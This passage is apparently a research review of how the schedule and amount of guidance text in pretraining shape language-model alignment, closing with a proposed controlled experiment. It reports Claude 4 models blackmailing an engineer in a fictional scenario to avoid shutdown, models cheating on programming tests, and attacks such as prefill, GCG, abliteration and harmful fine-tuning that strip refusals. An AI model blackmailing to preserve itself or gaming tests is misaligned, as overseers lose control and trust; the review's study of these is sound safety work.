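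They also tested whether a simple classifier could tell safe from harmful text using the model's internal activity. This was easiest in the models that started earliest, but these were not the safest under ordinary sampling. A model can apparently distinguish safe from harmful text more clearly without behaving more safely.

### Early exposure and later forgetting

The cleanest test of timing with a fixed amount of text uses material with no moral content. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained the models on text about music, and finally on chemistry, to see how much the models forgot.

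In the fixed-amount version, every model trained on each music text once. The researchers mixed none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the music into pretraining and kept the rest for the second stage. Models that saw more of the music in pretraining predicted music worse just before the chemistry training but better after it. This held for 30, 150 and 300 million tokens of music.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the best division lies between the two extremes, which is sensible advice for a developer who needs good performance both before and after further training. But they also report that retention improved steadily as more of the music moved into pretraining, so retention alone favours putting nearly all of it there.

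The experiment changes density as well as timing, because music makes up a small part of pretraining but all of the second stage. It also measures only text prediction, and a model could still predict moral comments after it stopped acting on them. Still, the two results cross, as the toy model of forgetting predicts. In that model, a late cluster of exposures is ahead at first and then falls behind a spread schedule.

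In another version, the researchers trained each model on music in the second stage until it stopped improving. The models were then almost equally good at music, whether or not pretraining had included it. After the chemistry training, the models with early exposure retained more of their musical ability. They had also trained on more music in total, so this version doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of amount, but it shows again that a test straight after training can miss a difference. Early exposure also helped when the second stage taught models to follow instructions, and in models with 1 billion parameters.

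To explain the advantage, Feng and colleagues analysed a simplified network with two layers. A single feature is enough to show the idea. Suppose the network multiplies an input by two parameters in turn, *u* and *v*, and the right value for their product is 1. With a learning rate of η, each training step on that feature makes these changes:

change in *u* = 2η(1 − *uv*)*v*

change in *v* = 2η(1 − *uv*)*u*

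Each parameter's change depends on the size of the other. If both are zero, neither ever changes. If both start at 0.01 and η is 0.01, they take about 200 steps to reach 0.5. If only 1% of the training data uses the feature, the average change is a hundredth as large, so the same growth takes about 20,000 steps. A long pretraining run can include that many steps, so the model can learn the feature even when little of the data uses it.

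In the theory, a network with no early exposure finishes pretraining with this feature at zero. Training on music cannot create it and alters features that web text also uses. Later training on chemistry overwrites those features, much as the second task overwrote the shared parameter in the three-parameter example of forgetting. A network with early exposure does have this feature, and because only music uses it, training on chemistry leaves it intact.

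The theory makes two assumptions that may not hold for guidance. The first is that unused parameters are exactly zero. In a real network they rarely are, and a late stage made up entirely of guidance could enlarge them quickly, in about 200 steps in the example. The second is that later training does not use the same features. It may do so if it includes conversations with customers, which raise questions of honesty far more often than chemistry lessons do.

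*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) likewise advises developers to add specialist text as early in training as possible. It also describes a limit. When the specialist text is scarce, mixing in more of it means repeating it, and the model starts to memorize. The paper splits the loss on new specialist text into two parts, which can be written like this, with *N* for the number of pretraining tokens:

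loss on new text = *A* × *N*^(−*p*) + *B* × *N*^*q*

The first part, the loss on the training text, falls as training continues. The second part, the gap between that loss and the loss on new text, grows. All four constants are positive, so the total falls at first and may later rise. If a developer spreads copies of a few thousand guidance documents over a whole training run, the total could reach the point where it rises. This is much less of a concern for Minder and colleagues, who wrote a new reflection for each document.

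### Critical periods and early personas

Minder and colleagues compare the benefit of an early start to a critical period. In animals, this is a stage of early development in which a temporary loss of sensory input can do permanent damage. A child whose squint goes uncorrected for too long may never see depth normally. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied the idea to artificial neural networks. According to *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025), later researchers found that the first passes over the data can determine whether a network learns to combine information from different sources, but they did not establish exactly when the critical period occurs.

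*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds the effect in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, so it does not depend on biology or a complicated network. In these networks, the effect depends on the number of layers and the structure of the data. The paper also links it to competition between sources of information. If a network can already predict the answer from one source, little error remains for it to learn from the other.

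This explanation fits late reflections only loosely. A model in midtraining can already predict web text well, but it has never had to write a reflection, so it still has plenty of error to learn from. A strict critical period would also mean that no amount of late guidance could have the same effect as early guidance. This cannot be true of every kind of guidance, because Tice and colleagues' late documents changed the pretrained models more than early ones did. A weaker version might still be true of norms that a model has to extend to new situations.

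A more specific explanation concerns the characters a model learns to imitate. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers have found that adding a fixed list of numbers, called a persona vector, to this state can make the model's answers more sycophantic or more malicious. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for these vectors in saved copies of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3. They found the vectors as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and those early vectors still steered the finished assistant.

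If a model's range of characters forms this early, guidance from the first step could help shape that range, while late guidance would have to work with the range that already exists. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that the vectors kept changing in detail throughout pretraining. And even if a trait such as malice forms early, the assistant may not end up with it, because post-training still selects among the traits.

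The result also fits poorly with the experiment on delayed safety data. Under ordinary sampling, introducing the data after 20% or 60% of training was often better than including it from the start. The 20% mark comes about ninety times later than the point at which the persona vectors appeared in OLMo-3. If that point were decisive, both delayed starts should have been worse than an immediate one, and the 20% start should have been nearly as bad as the 60% start.

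### Recency, the learning rate and the optimizer's memory

Late guidance has the advantage of being recent. Minder and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that it helped against attacks because recent practice with reflections may strengthen the refusals that post-training then teaches. A falling learning rate works against late guidance, as Luo and colleagues found with high-quality text, so placing guidance last is not always best.

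The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, adds another effect. Minder and colleagues used AdamW, a common optimizer that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step before it makes the new change. This shrinking is called weight decay, and it gives training a limited memory:

new parameters = (1 − ηλ) × old parameters − η × update

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With their peak learning rate of 0.0002 and a λ of 0.1, the decay removes 0.002% of every parameter it applies to at each step, so after 50,000 steps only 37% of an earlier change remains. Shane Bergsma, Nolan Dey and Joel Hestness measured how much finished models retained from each part of training. They used how much of an earlier change remains after decay to predict the best point in training for good data.

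The settings of the 3-billion-parameter run with reflections throughout give these values:

| Point in the run | Learning rate, relative to its peak | Part of the change that survives weight decay | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After warm-up (step 3,000) | 100% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Halfway | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Start of the last tenth | 100% | 78% | 78% |
| Middle of the last tenth | 50% | 94% | 47% |
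| Start of the last hundredth | 10% | Nearly 100% | 10% |

A single comment therefore leaves the strongest direct trace if it appears at the start of the last tenth of training, just before the learning rate falls. A comment in the first steps leaves almost no direct trace by the end. The model can still keep what it learned early, because later text that uses the same knowledge renews it. For example, a model keeps its grammar because it goes on reading grammatical sentences. Norms that appear only in comments might get no such renewal if the comments stopped, so early guidance alone might not have worked as well as guidance throughout.

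The same arithmetic casts doubt on memory as the main explanation of the dilemma results. At the smaller size, the average late reflection leaves a direct trace about 0.8 times as large as that of the average reflection in the model with reflections throughout training. At the larger size, the run is long enough for weight decay to remove most of the early traces, which raises the ratio to about 1.8. If these traces were the main cause, late reflections should have caught up as the models grew. Instead, their deficit on the dilemmas grew from 4 points to 19, and their small advantage against attacks stayed about the same.

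## What later training does to the guidance

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant before users interact with it, and customers may then train it further on their own data. Each step can bring out what the model learned from guidance text, leave it unused or overwrite it.

### Guidance before and after post-training

Minder and colleagues found that most of the benefit of reflections appeared only after post-training, which widened the lead on the constitution test from about 3 points to 11.5. When they tested checkpoints saved throughout pretraining, the models with and without reflections were almost indistinguishable.

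By contrast, the verdicts of Li and colleagues worked before any post-training. When the raw model had to complete harmful texts, the attack success rate was 2.9% with verdicts and 9.9% without. Ordinary post-training then removed this benefit. The table shows how often the finished models complied with harmful requests, depending on which training stages contained verdicts.

| Verdicts in | Prefill attack | GCG attack, DirectHarm4 | GCG attack, AdvBench |
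|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64% | 21% | 36% |
| Pretraining only | 65% | 22% | 60% |
| Post-training only | 18% | 5% | 7% |
| Both stages | 7% | 3% | 2% |

If segments were about 100 words long, pretraining contained about 750 million verdicts. On their own, these gave the finished model no protection, while the far smaller number in post-training gave it a good deal. This is probably because ordinary post-training consists of answers without verdicts, so the model learns that an assistant's answers don't contain any and stops checking itself.

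Once post-training included verdicts, those in pretraining also made the model less likely to misjudge harmful text or to stop giving verdicts under attack. This comparison changes both the number of verdicts and when they appear, so it can't separate the effect of amount from that of schedule. Li and colleagues also found that larger models learned to classify unsafe text from post-training alone much better than small ones did, though a gap remained at 4 billion parameters.

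### How persona binding works

Minder and colleagues explain their own result by persona binding. They start from the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that post-training picks out and refines one of them as the assistant. In their recipe, the process would go like this:

1. In pretraining, the special marker comes before every reflection, and the text after it always has the same kind of author. This character notices the buyers whom the uncle cheated, objects in the first person and cites articles.
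2. In post-training, the same marker opens the assistant's turn, so the model begins each answer in a context where it expects this character.
3. The example answers are in the character's voice. The model already finds such text fairly likely, so training mostly strengthens what is there and extends it from commenting on documents to answering people.
4. When a user later raises something that the examples did not cover, the assistant can draw on the rest of the character.

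The third step would fail if the example answers had a different voice. The model would learn that a different speaker follows the marker, and the character would remain one of many it can produce.

To test this, Minder and colleagues kept the prompts but either restored the original answers from the source datasets or replaced the marker with an ordinary chat header. Changing the answers affected the results, while changing the marker made little difference. For the larger model with reflections in both periods, the attack success rate was 39% after post-training on the original answers and 12% on the rewritten ones.

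Much of that improvement comes from the rewritten answers rather than from pretraining. The answers teach the constitution directly, and they helped the untreated model as well. The researchers therefore subtracted the untreated model's gain from the gain of the model with reflections throughout pretraining. The difference was large only on the moral dilemmas. On those dilemmas, the model with reflections only in midtraining gained about as much as the untreated one, as if it had no character for post-training to pick out.

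The amount of post-training text cannot explain this, since the rewritten answers were shorter, with 76 million tokens counted towards the loss against 119 million for the originals. The finding is limited to the larger scale, as the two sets of answers led to similar results on the dilemmas at 1.7 billion parameters.

### What carries over without practice

The fourth step is the one that would make pretraining guidance worthwhile, because post-training can't cover every case. Minder and colleagues' test with missing citations is directly relevant to this step. When they removed an article from post-training, the assistant still cited it 21% as often as usual, on average over five articles.

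The untreated model never cited a missing article, but it had no information that the article existed. Its zero citations rule out lucky guessing but don't show whether it shared the norm. The assistant also never cited one particular article of the five, which is very rare in the pretraining reflections. This hints that the number of exposures matters, but it is only one case.

Two further tests examined how robust the character is. One dropped the chat format and presented each question as the next line of a plain transcript between a user and an assistant. The other used abliteration, which finds the direction in the model's internal state that best separates harmful from harmless prompts and removes it from the parameters. Both changes destroyed the models' refusals, and the models with reflections lost the most. Scores on the constitution test and the dilemmas barely moved without the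 chat format. They worsened under abliteration, but the models with early reflections kept their lead.

So refusing seems to depend on a narrow habit, while preferences between written options seem to have a broader base. It is too early to call those preferences deep values, because the tests only compare the probabilities of two or four given answers. A model that gives the honest answer the highest probability may still write a fraudulent email when asked.

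### Erosion by chemistry, and repair

Further training can weaken guidance even when that training has nothing to do with the norms. After training on chemistry, all of Minder and colleagues' models did worse on the constitution test and the dilemmas, though the models with early reflections stayed ahead of the others on both. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across the models, and early reflections gave no clear protection against this increase.

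Part of the drop in score after the chemistry training came from the answer format. The model with reflections throughout pretraining had scored 67% on the constitution test before that training, and it scored 40% afterward when asked for a single letter. When the researchers instead had it complete a sentence that committed it to an option, it scored 55% to 57%, depending on the wording. By these figures, about three fifths of the apparent loss came from the model becoming worse at answering with a letter.

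Mixing only 3,000 safety conversations from post-training into the chemistry data, equal to 5% of the chemistry samples, brought compliance with harmful requests back down to about 2% and eliminated most of the other losses.

The recovery on the constitution test is surprising because the share of safety conversations in post-training had hardly affected that score. If tens of thousands of safety conversations did not teach the constitution, 3,000 are unlikely to have retaught it. More probably, they kept the assistant's voice and answering habits in use, and the norms remained accessible through that voice and those habits.

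### Is replay a form of spaced review?

In people, a review after a gap slows later forgetting. For a single conversation, replay is also a review after a gap. If the chemistry training used batches of 128, as post-training did, a replayed conversation reappeared on average about 1,400 steps after its first appearance.

The assistant's behaviour as a whole was trained throughout the chemistry phase and tested immediately afterwards, so there was no gap between training and test. If the replayed conversations were spread evenly, each chemistry training step would have contained about six of them.

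Recency remains a possible explanation. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that their animal-welfare documents had extra influence because the model learned them last. The loss of that advantage after 5,000 ordinary training examples fits this suspicion. They also suggest that mixing such documents throughout pretraining might work even better, which would not follow if only recency mattered.

The simplest explanation of replay is that it protects against interference, as in the three-parameter network that alternates between two questions. When safety conversations are in the same batch, a change that damages refusals raises the loss, and training corrects it at once. Replay doesn't need to strengthen memory for this to work. If this explanation is right, the protection should end when replay ends.

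If replay works like spaced review, a model should forget the guidance more slowly even after replay stops. Minder and colleagues tested their models only while replay was still going on, so their result can't show whether this happens. They also compared some replay with none, which changes the amount of guidance along with its timing. If replay protects the guidance only while it continues, developers need to include guidance text in every later round of training.

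### When outsiders control the fine-tuning

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can require fine-tuning to include replay of the model's earlier post-training examples. In their main fine-tuning tests, Li and colleagues replayed about 30 of these examples for each model, and they prompted the model trained with verdicts to begin each answer with a verdict. Under these conditions, the model with verdicts in both stages complied with almost no harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, and with 7% after fine-tuning on harmful instructions with compliant answers. The model without verdicts complied with more than 75% after the harmful fine-tuning.

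When verdicts appeared only in post-training, their effect also survived later training on mathematics, but longer training on the harmful examples quickly erased it. In this case, guidance in pretraining made the behaviour more durable, as its advocates hope.

The benefit depended on the company supplying the 30 examples and the opening marker. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can train it on anything and start its answers however they like. Without them, compliance rose from 0% to 20.75% after the mathematics training and from 7% to 79.5% after the harmful training. Li and colleagues describe this as an unsolved failure of their method.

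They removed both aids together, so it isn't clear which one had helped. The harmful training set contains 330 instructions, and 30 additional examples could have had an effect on a set that size. But the marker may have mattered more. It forces the model to begin with a verdict, and a model that has only stopped volunteering verdicts may still give a correct one when it has to. In that case, the marker would be prompting the model to use what it had already learned rather than teaching it again.

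### Model spec midtraining

The guidance discussed so far consists of comments on other people's texts. Several groups instead write whole documents about the norms and train on them shortly before post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied how such documents change what a model learns from later examples. "Model Spec" is another term for a constitution. (The first author, Chloe Li, is not the Li of the verdict recipe.)

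In their clearest experiment, they wrote two specs that explain the same preference for cream cheese over Brie, one by a love of affordable things and the other by a love of American things. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper art and transport, and the other took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Since the cheese conversations were identical, the documents must have determined how the models generalized from them. Training on the documents without the conversations had a weaker effect.

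The same method worked on a more serious problem. In the test, a model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The spec explains why fear of being shut down is a poor guide to action. Later training used only short conversations that follow the spec, with no email or tools.

| Model | Harmful action before | With documents and conversations | With conversations that include written reasoning, no documents |
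|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 5% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 7% | 14% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. The verdicts and the reflections showed the same pattern, but the models here were at least eight times as large and were tested on their actions instead of multiple-choice answers.

The researchers also varied the amount of later training, raising the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. When trained on the documents first, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach the same result. Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth, or a tenth if the conversations included written reasoning. At the largest amounts, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents if the conversations included reasoning, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero.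 Documents may therefore matter most when later examples are scarce. The researchers did not test in this experiment how many documents a model needs or when they should come.

Another comparison changed the content but kept the number of tokens fixed. Adding explanations to a short list of rules helped, and so did adding more detailed rules. Explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

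### Anthropic's tests on Claude

Anthropic has applied similar methods to its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes experiments that followed the discovery that Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

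Models trained on more document tokens generally did better. But the smaller document sets were not random samples of the larger ones, so they differed in content as well as size.

Training on about 30 million tokens of later conversations, in which an assistant declines a temptation much like the one in the test, lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%. Just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like conversations. Most of that effect came from a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, which lowered the rate from 19% to about 1%. Because equally long texts can differ this much in effect, comparing two schedules is risky unless the comments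 in both are equally good.

Kutasov and colleagues also found what looks like incomplete binding, where a model learns about a character without fully adopting it. After training on the documents, a model gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

To see whether the effect would last, Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on the constitution documents, through reinforcement learning. The versions that were better at the start were still better at the end. But the researchers chose training tasks that reward harmless behaviour, because these seemed most likely to reduce misbehaviour further. The experiment therefore shows that documents and safety training add to each other, but not that guidance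 survives training that conflicts with it. The researchers say they would not expect it to prevent cheating where the rewards encourage cheating.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 never blackmail in this test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. This improvement can't be credited to the documents alone, because Anthropic changed much else in the same period and trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resemble the test.

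### OpenAI's less favourable result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test in conditions close to those of a commercial reasoning model. The researchers took a model the size of o4-mini after standard pretraining and made three versions. They trained the first on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs face a temptation and behave well. They trained the second on the same number of documents in which the AIs behave badly. The third skipped this stage. Both sets of documents came from Tice and colleagues.

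All three versions then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions that require reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide or exaggerate the effect of the documents. The finished models were equally capable.

On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the three versions ranked in the expected order. The differences between them were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and all three scored much higher. The differences were smaller still on questions from a textbook, which were a little less similar to the documents.

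Seven tests in chat form covered behaviour such as deception, blackmail and removing safety checks. On five, it made little difference whether the documents had shown good or bad AIs. The version with good examples did better on blackmail, and the version with bad examples did better on concern for people's long-term welfare. On all seven tests, both versions scored at least as well as the one without documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI misbehaviour may make the issue more prominent to a model, whichever way the stories end.

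Tests with tools and tasks did not show a clear difference between the versions either. Some gave the model programming problems that it could pass only by cheating, and others gave it chances to break rules in secret. The version with good examples came first on two of these tests and last on another, and the average scores did not differ significantly.

Reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did. Alignment improved during this stage on every chat test except blackmail, so the later training did not simply erode the guidance. It shifted the scores of all three versions in the same direction, and by more than the versions differed from one another.

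OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. It notes that a different kind of document, more documents or an earlier start might work better, and that documents about AI tests could teach a model to recognize when someone is testing it.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Documents | Later training | Effect on tests unlike the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens of AIs choosing well or badly | Reasoning tasks, no safety training | No consistent effect |
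| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution documents and stories | General chat, then rewards for harmlessness | Large, and it lasted |
| *Model Spec Midtraining* | 41 million tokens explaining a spec | Conversations that follow the spec | Large |

OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as *Model Spec Midtraining*, so a shortage of text is a poor explanation. The content may explain more. OpenAI's documents mainly show what an AI did and why it avoided the alternative, while the other documents set out general principles and the reasons for them. The Anthropic experiments with transcripts suggest that reasons matter a great deal.

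The later training differed even more. In both successful studies, it included examples or rewards that agreed with the documents. OpenAI's covered only mathematics, programming and similar subjects, so nothing in it connected the assistant with the well-behaved AIs in the stories. If guidance has little effect until post-training reinforces it, we would expect these results. It would also mean that OpenAI measured the effect of the documents alone, while the other groups measured what documents add to safety training.

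OpenAI's comparison was also stricter because it included a control version of the documents with bad examples. Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on documents with models that were not. By that standard, OpenAI's documents also helped on some of the chat tests, and only the control showed that the good behaviour in the stories was probably not the cause. Anthropic might have found something similar with such a control, although the cheese experiment shows that content can matter.

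*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* comes closest to testing these explanations in a single setting, the trading ships whose dispatchers either follow a charter or pursue profit. When later examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, documents about the whole charter raised obedience to the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. In a second setting, an invented programming language, training on half of the special rules made the models *less* likely to use the other half, which they had learned only from documents, so demonstrating only some rules can apparently weaken the use of the others.

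The study also compared two kinds of later training on tasks where the charter and profit agree. After fine-tuning on example answers, a model with charter documents followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than one without. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. Neither kind of training contradicted the charter, so a conflict with it can't explain the smaller difference. A possible reason is that profit was the easier rule to discover by trial and error, and following it never lowered the model's reward.

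Models that stopped obeying the charter still knew what it said. The model that switched to profit after 164 contrary examples could still recite the charter, and in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as the model that obeyed it. Models that wrote out their reasoning during reinforcement learning often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes in phrases they could only have learned from the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew.

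## An experiment that separates schedule from amount

The experiments that come closest to testing the schedule of guidance text all changed something else too. Three of the experiments in the table used text other than guidance text.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Interval between verdicts | Number of verdicts, and how often the finished model checks its own answers |
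| Minder and colleagues | Position (random point or end of document) | Wording of the reflections |
| Minder and colleagues | Coverage (flagged documents, others or both) | Probably the number of reflections |
| Minder and colleagues | Timing (throughout or midtraining) | Recency, learning rate, reflections per step |
| Tice and colleagues | Timing of documents about AI | Number of documents, or their density |
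| Feng and colleagues | Timing of text about music | Density and recency |
| Zuo and colleagues | Gap between repeats of mathematics | Mixture of data and length of training |
| Gu and colleagues | Share of biographies in the text | Exposures per biography and length of training |

A cleaner experiment would show every model the same comments the same number of times, vary only how the comments are arranged, and then give every model the same post-training.

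### Twelve arrangements of the same comments

The smaller set-up of Minder and colleagues, which trains a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 50,863 steps, would be a practical base. The experiment would need 2.5 million documents, each with one reflection on its first half and one on its second. A generator would write each reflection using only the half it covers. The total would be 5 million reflections, half as many as the standard recipe uses at this size.

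The researchers would then vary spacing on a large scale. The annotated documents could come in an early cluster (steps 3,000 to 8,200), in a late cluster (steps 37,800 to 43,000), or evenly from step 3,000 to step 43,000. In this set-up the learning rate stays at its peak from step 3,000 to about step 45,800, so it would be the same for every comment. Annotated documents would fill about half of each batch in a cluster but about 7% in the spread schedule. This difference in density is unavoidable if the total number of annotated documents is fixed.

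The researchers could compare many reflections in few documents with few reflections in many documents by cutting each document in two. One version of the data would keep the documents whole, with two reflections each. The other would split them into separate documents with one reflection each, and place the two halves far apart within the same training period. Both versions would contain the same words. The researchers would have to pack halves from different documents into the same training window, or the halves would take up twice as much of the run.

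This comparison also needs a format that lets the model use the first reflection in a document when predicting the second, while still hiding both from the ordinary text. The model may learn less from a second reflection because it can copy from the first, but the existing format prevents this copying.

To test position, each reflection would appear in the same words either directly after the passage it discusses or at the end of its half. For example, the comment on the uncle's odometer would come after the odometer passage or after the honey passage. Existing reflections are easy to move because *reflection sample 2k*, a published extract of Minder and colleagues' data, lists the character and token at which each one belongs. A reflection can move later in a document but not earlier, because it has to follow the passage it discusses.

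The experiment has twelve conditions, one for each combination of three schedules, two ways of dividing the documents and two positions. Researchers can therefore compare the two positions, for example, with everything else equal.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Four simple hypotheses lead to different results:

| Hypothesis | Early cluster, late cluster or spread | Whole or cut documents |
|---|---|---|
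| Only the amount matters | All three score the same | No difference |
| Spacing helps | Spread beats both clusters | Cut documents do better |
| Recency matters most | Late cluster does at least as well as spread, and early cluster does worst | No difference |
| Early guidance becomes fixed | Early cluster and spread both beat late cluster | No difference |

More than one hypothesis could be partly true. For instance, if the spread schedule worked best and the early cluster second best, both spacing and an early start might have helped. Position is a separate question, but the amount-only hypothesis predicts that it makes no difference either.

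The amount-only hypothesis is the hardest to confirm, because an insensitive test would also show no differences between schedules. The experiment therefore needs control runs on the same documents with the comments removed. If models trained with comments did not clearly beat these controls, equal scores for the three schedules would be weak evidence for the hypothesis. Each document has to move with its comments, so the controls would also show whether moving the documents alone has an effect.

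### Matching the time since the last comment

A spread schedule can score higher simply because its last comments come closer to the test. The proposed design prevents this by ending both the late cluster and the spread schedule at step 43,000. About 7,900 steps (15 billion tokens) of ordinary text follow.

The average comment still appears earlier in training in the spread schedule than in the late cluster. With the optimizer settings of Minder and colleagues, weight decay alone would leave the direct traces of the spread comments more than a quarter weaker, on average, than those of the late cluster. Recency therefore could not explain a better result from the spread schedule, but it might explain a better result from the late cluster, which is why the design also needs the early cluster.

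Researchers should test the models at step 43,000, at the end of pretraining, after post-training, and after further training on an unrelated subject. The late cluster could lead at first and fall behind later, as it does in the toy model of forgetting.

Post-training could also hide differences between the schedules, because the assistant's example answers cite the same articles as the reflections. To avoid this, the researchers could leave some articles out of post-training, as Minder and colleagues did with five, and test the model on those articles separately.

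### Switching off the model's own comments

A model trained on guidance text may continue to write it. The models in Li and colleagues' interval test therefore differed in how often they checked their own answers, as well as in what they might have learned about harm.

Giving every model the same post-training removes the most obvious cause of this difference. It may not remove all of it, since pretraining can also affect how reliably a model writes verdicts. Each model should therefore answer the same harmful requests under three conditions:

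- The model writes verdicts whenever it chooses.
- The researchers insert the marker that opens a verdict every 100 words, so that every model makes the same number of checks.
- The researchers set the probability of that marker to zero, so that the model cannot write a verdict at all.

In one example from Li and colleagues, the attacker supplies the opening of an answer about breaking into a car. The model finishes a muddled sentence about making a wedge, labels it "Unsafe" and stops. If the label were blocked, the model would have to continue, and a judge could check whether it gave useful instructions. If models trained on different schedules behave differently only when they can write such labels, then the schedule affects the checking habit and not what they would otherwise write.

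The constitution test scores the model before it writes anything, so it already tests the model without its habit of commenting. But some models may need to comment on a case before they can apply a norm, so the researchers should also run a version in which each model comments before it chooses. The difference between the two scores would show how much the model depends on its own comments.

### Cost

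A run at this size takes 9.9 hours on 80 GPUs, or about 790 GPU-hours. Twelve conditions with three runs each would take about 28,000 GPU-hours, or 15 days on the same 80 GPUs. Controls for the three schedules would add nine runs and 7,100 GPU-hours. Generating the reflections would take about 1,300 more GPU-hours at the rate Minder and colleagues achieved for their first ten million.

The four versions with a late cluster train only on ordinary text until step 37,800, so they could share a run until then. This would save about 5,300 GPU-hours, but all four results would depend on the same early training, which would leave fewer independent runs for comparing the late cluster with other schedules.

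At 1.7 billion parameters, reflections had almost no effect on results for the moral dilemmas, so a test of unfamiliar cases would probably need the larger set-up, with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. One such run takes 6,300 GPU-hours, so all 36 would take about 227,000. Comparing only the three schedules, with three runs each, would take about 57,000.

### Precision on a fixed set of questions

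The constitution test has 678 questions. If two models each score about 50%, and their results are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 678) = 5.3 percentage points

On the 217 hardest questions, it is 9.4 points. At this size, the standard recipe raised the score on the whole test by 11 points, so an independent comparison could miss a schedule effect almost half as large as the effect of including reflections.

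A paired comparison is more precise because both models answer the same questions. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which model is better, so the uncertainty comes only from *d*, the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. When the scores are close, the 95% margin of error on their difference is about 1.96 × √(*d* / *n*) for *n* questions.

| Questions that exactly one model gets right | Margin, 678 questions | Margin, 217 questions |
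|---|---|---|
| 50% (as if independent) | 5.3 points | 9.4 points |
| 30% | 4.1 points | 7.3 points |
| 20% | 3.4 points | 6.0 points |
| 10% | 2.4 points | 4.2 points |

Suppose two models score 34% and 30%, and the better model alone is right on 82 questions while the other alone is right on 54. McNemar's test, which Minder and colleagues use for paired comparisons, compares these two counts. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. A test that treated the two scores as independent would not find a significant difference. Pairing helps less if the models are mostly guessing, because they then agree less often.

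Four times as many questions would also halve every margin in the table. Language models wrote all but eight of the existing questions, so new ones would cost little compared with the training runs. They would help most in the separate test of articles missing from post-training. If the questions are evenly divided among the 35 articles, five articles account for only about 97 questions, which gives an independent margin of 14 points.

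### Variation between training runs

Even a perfect test cannot show whether a difference would appear again if the researchers retrained the models. Two runs on the same data can end with different scores because they start from different random parameters or shuffle the data differently. A number called the seed determines these random choices.

Neither Minder and colleagues nor Li and colleagues estimate this variation, so nobody can say whether a gap of three or four points between two schedules is unusual.

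Three runs from a single condition are too few to estimate the standard deviation across seeds, because the true value could plausibly be anything from half to six times the measured one. Pooling all 36 runs from the twelve conditions narrows that range to between about 0.8 and 1.4 times, if results vary equally across seeds in every condition.

The full set of combinations also makes the main comparisons more precise. All 18 runs with one position can be compared with all 18 runs with the other, and any two schedules have 12 runs each. The table gives the resulting 95% margins, in percentage points:

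| Standard deviation between seeds | Two single conditions (3 runs each) | Two schedules (12 runs each) | Two positions (18 runs each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 points | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 points | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

These margins apply only to the questions in the test. A claim about new questions must also include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which additional runs do not remove. The averages could also hide an interaction, for example if position mattered only when the comments were clustered.

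A sensible first step would be to train three models on the spread schedule and three on its control, which would take about 4,700 GPU-hours. If the gap between the two conditions were no larger than the variation between seeds, the other conditions would not be worth running at this scale.

### The planted documents

Some relevant data already exist. Minder and colleagues added a stream of 60,000 planted documents to their training mix and released it, but never analysed its effects. The stream makes up about 0.01% of the mix, which they had prepared for a trillion tokens. They trained on only the first half of the mix, so their largest models probably saw about 30,000 of the planted documents.

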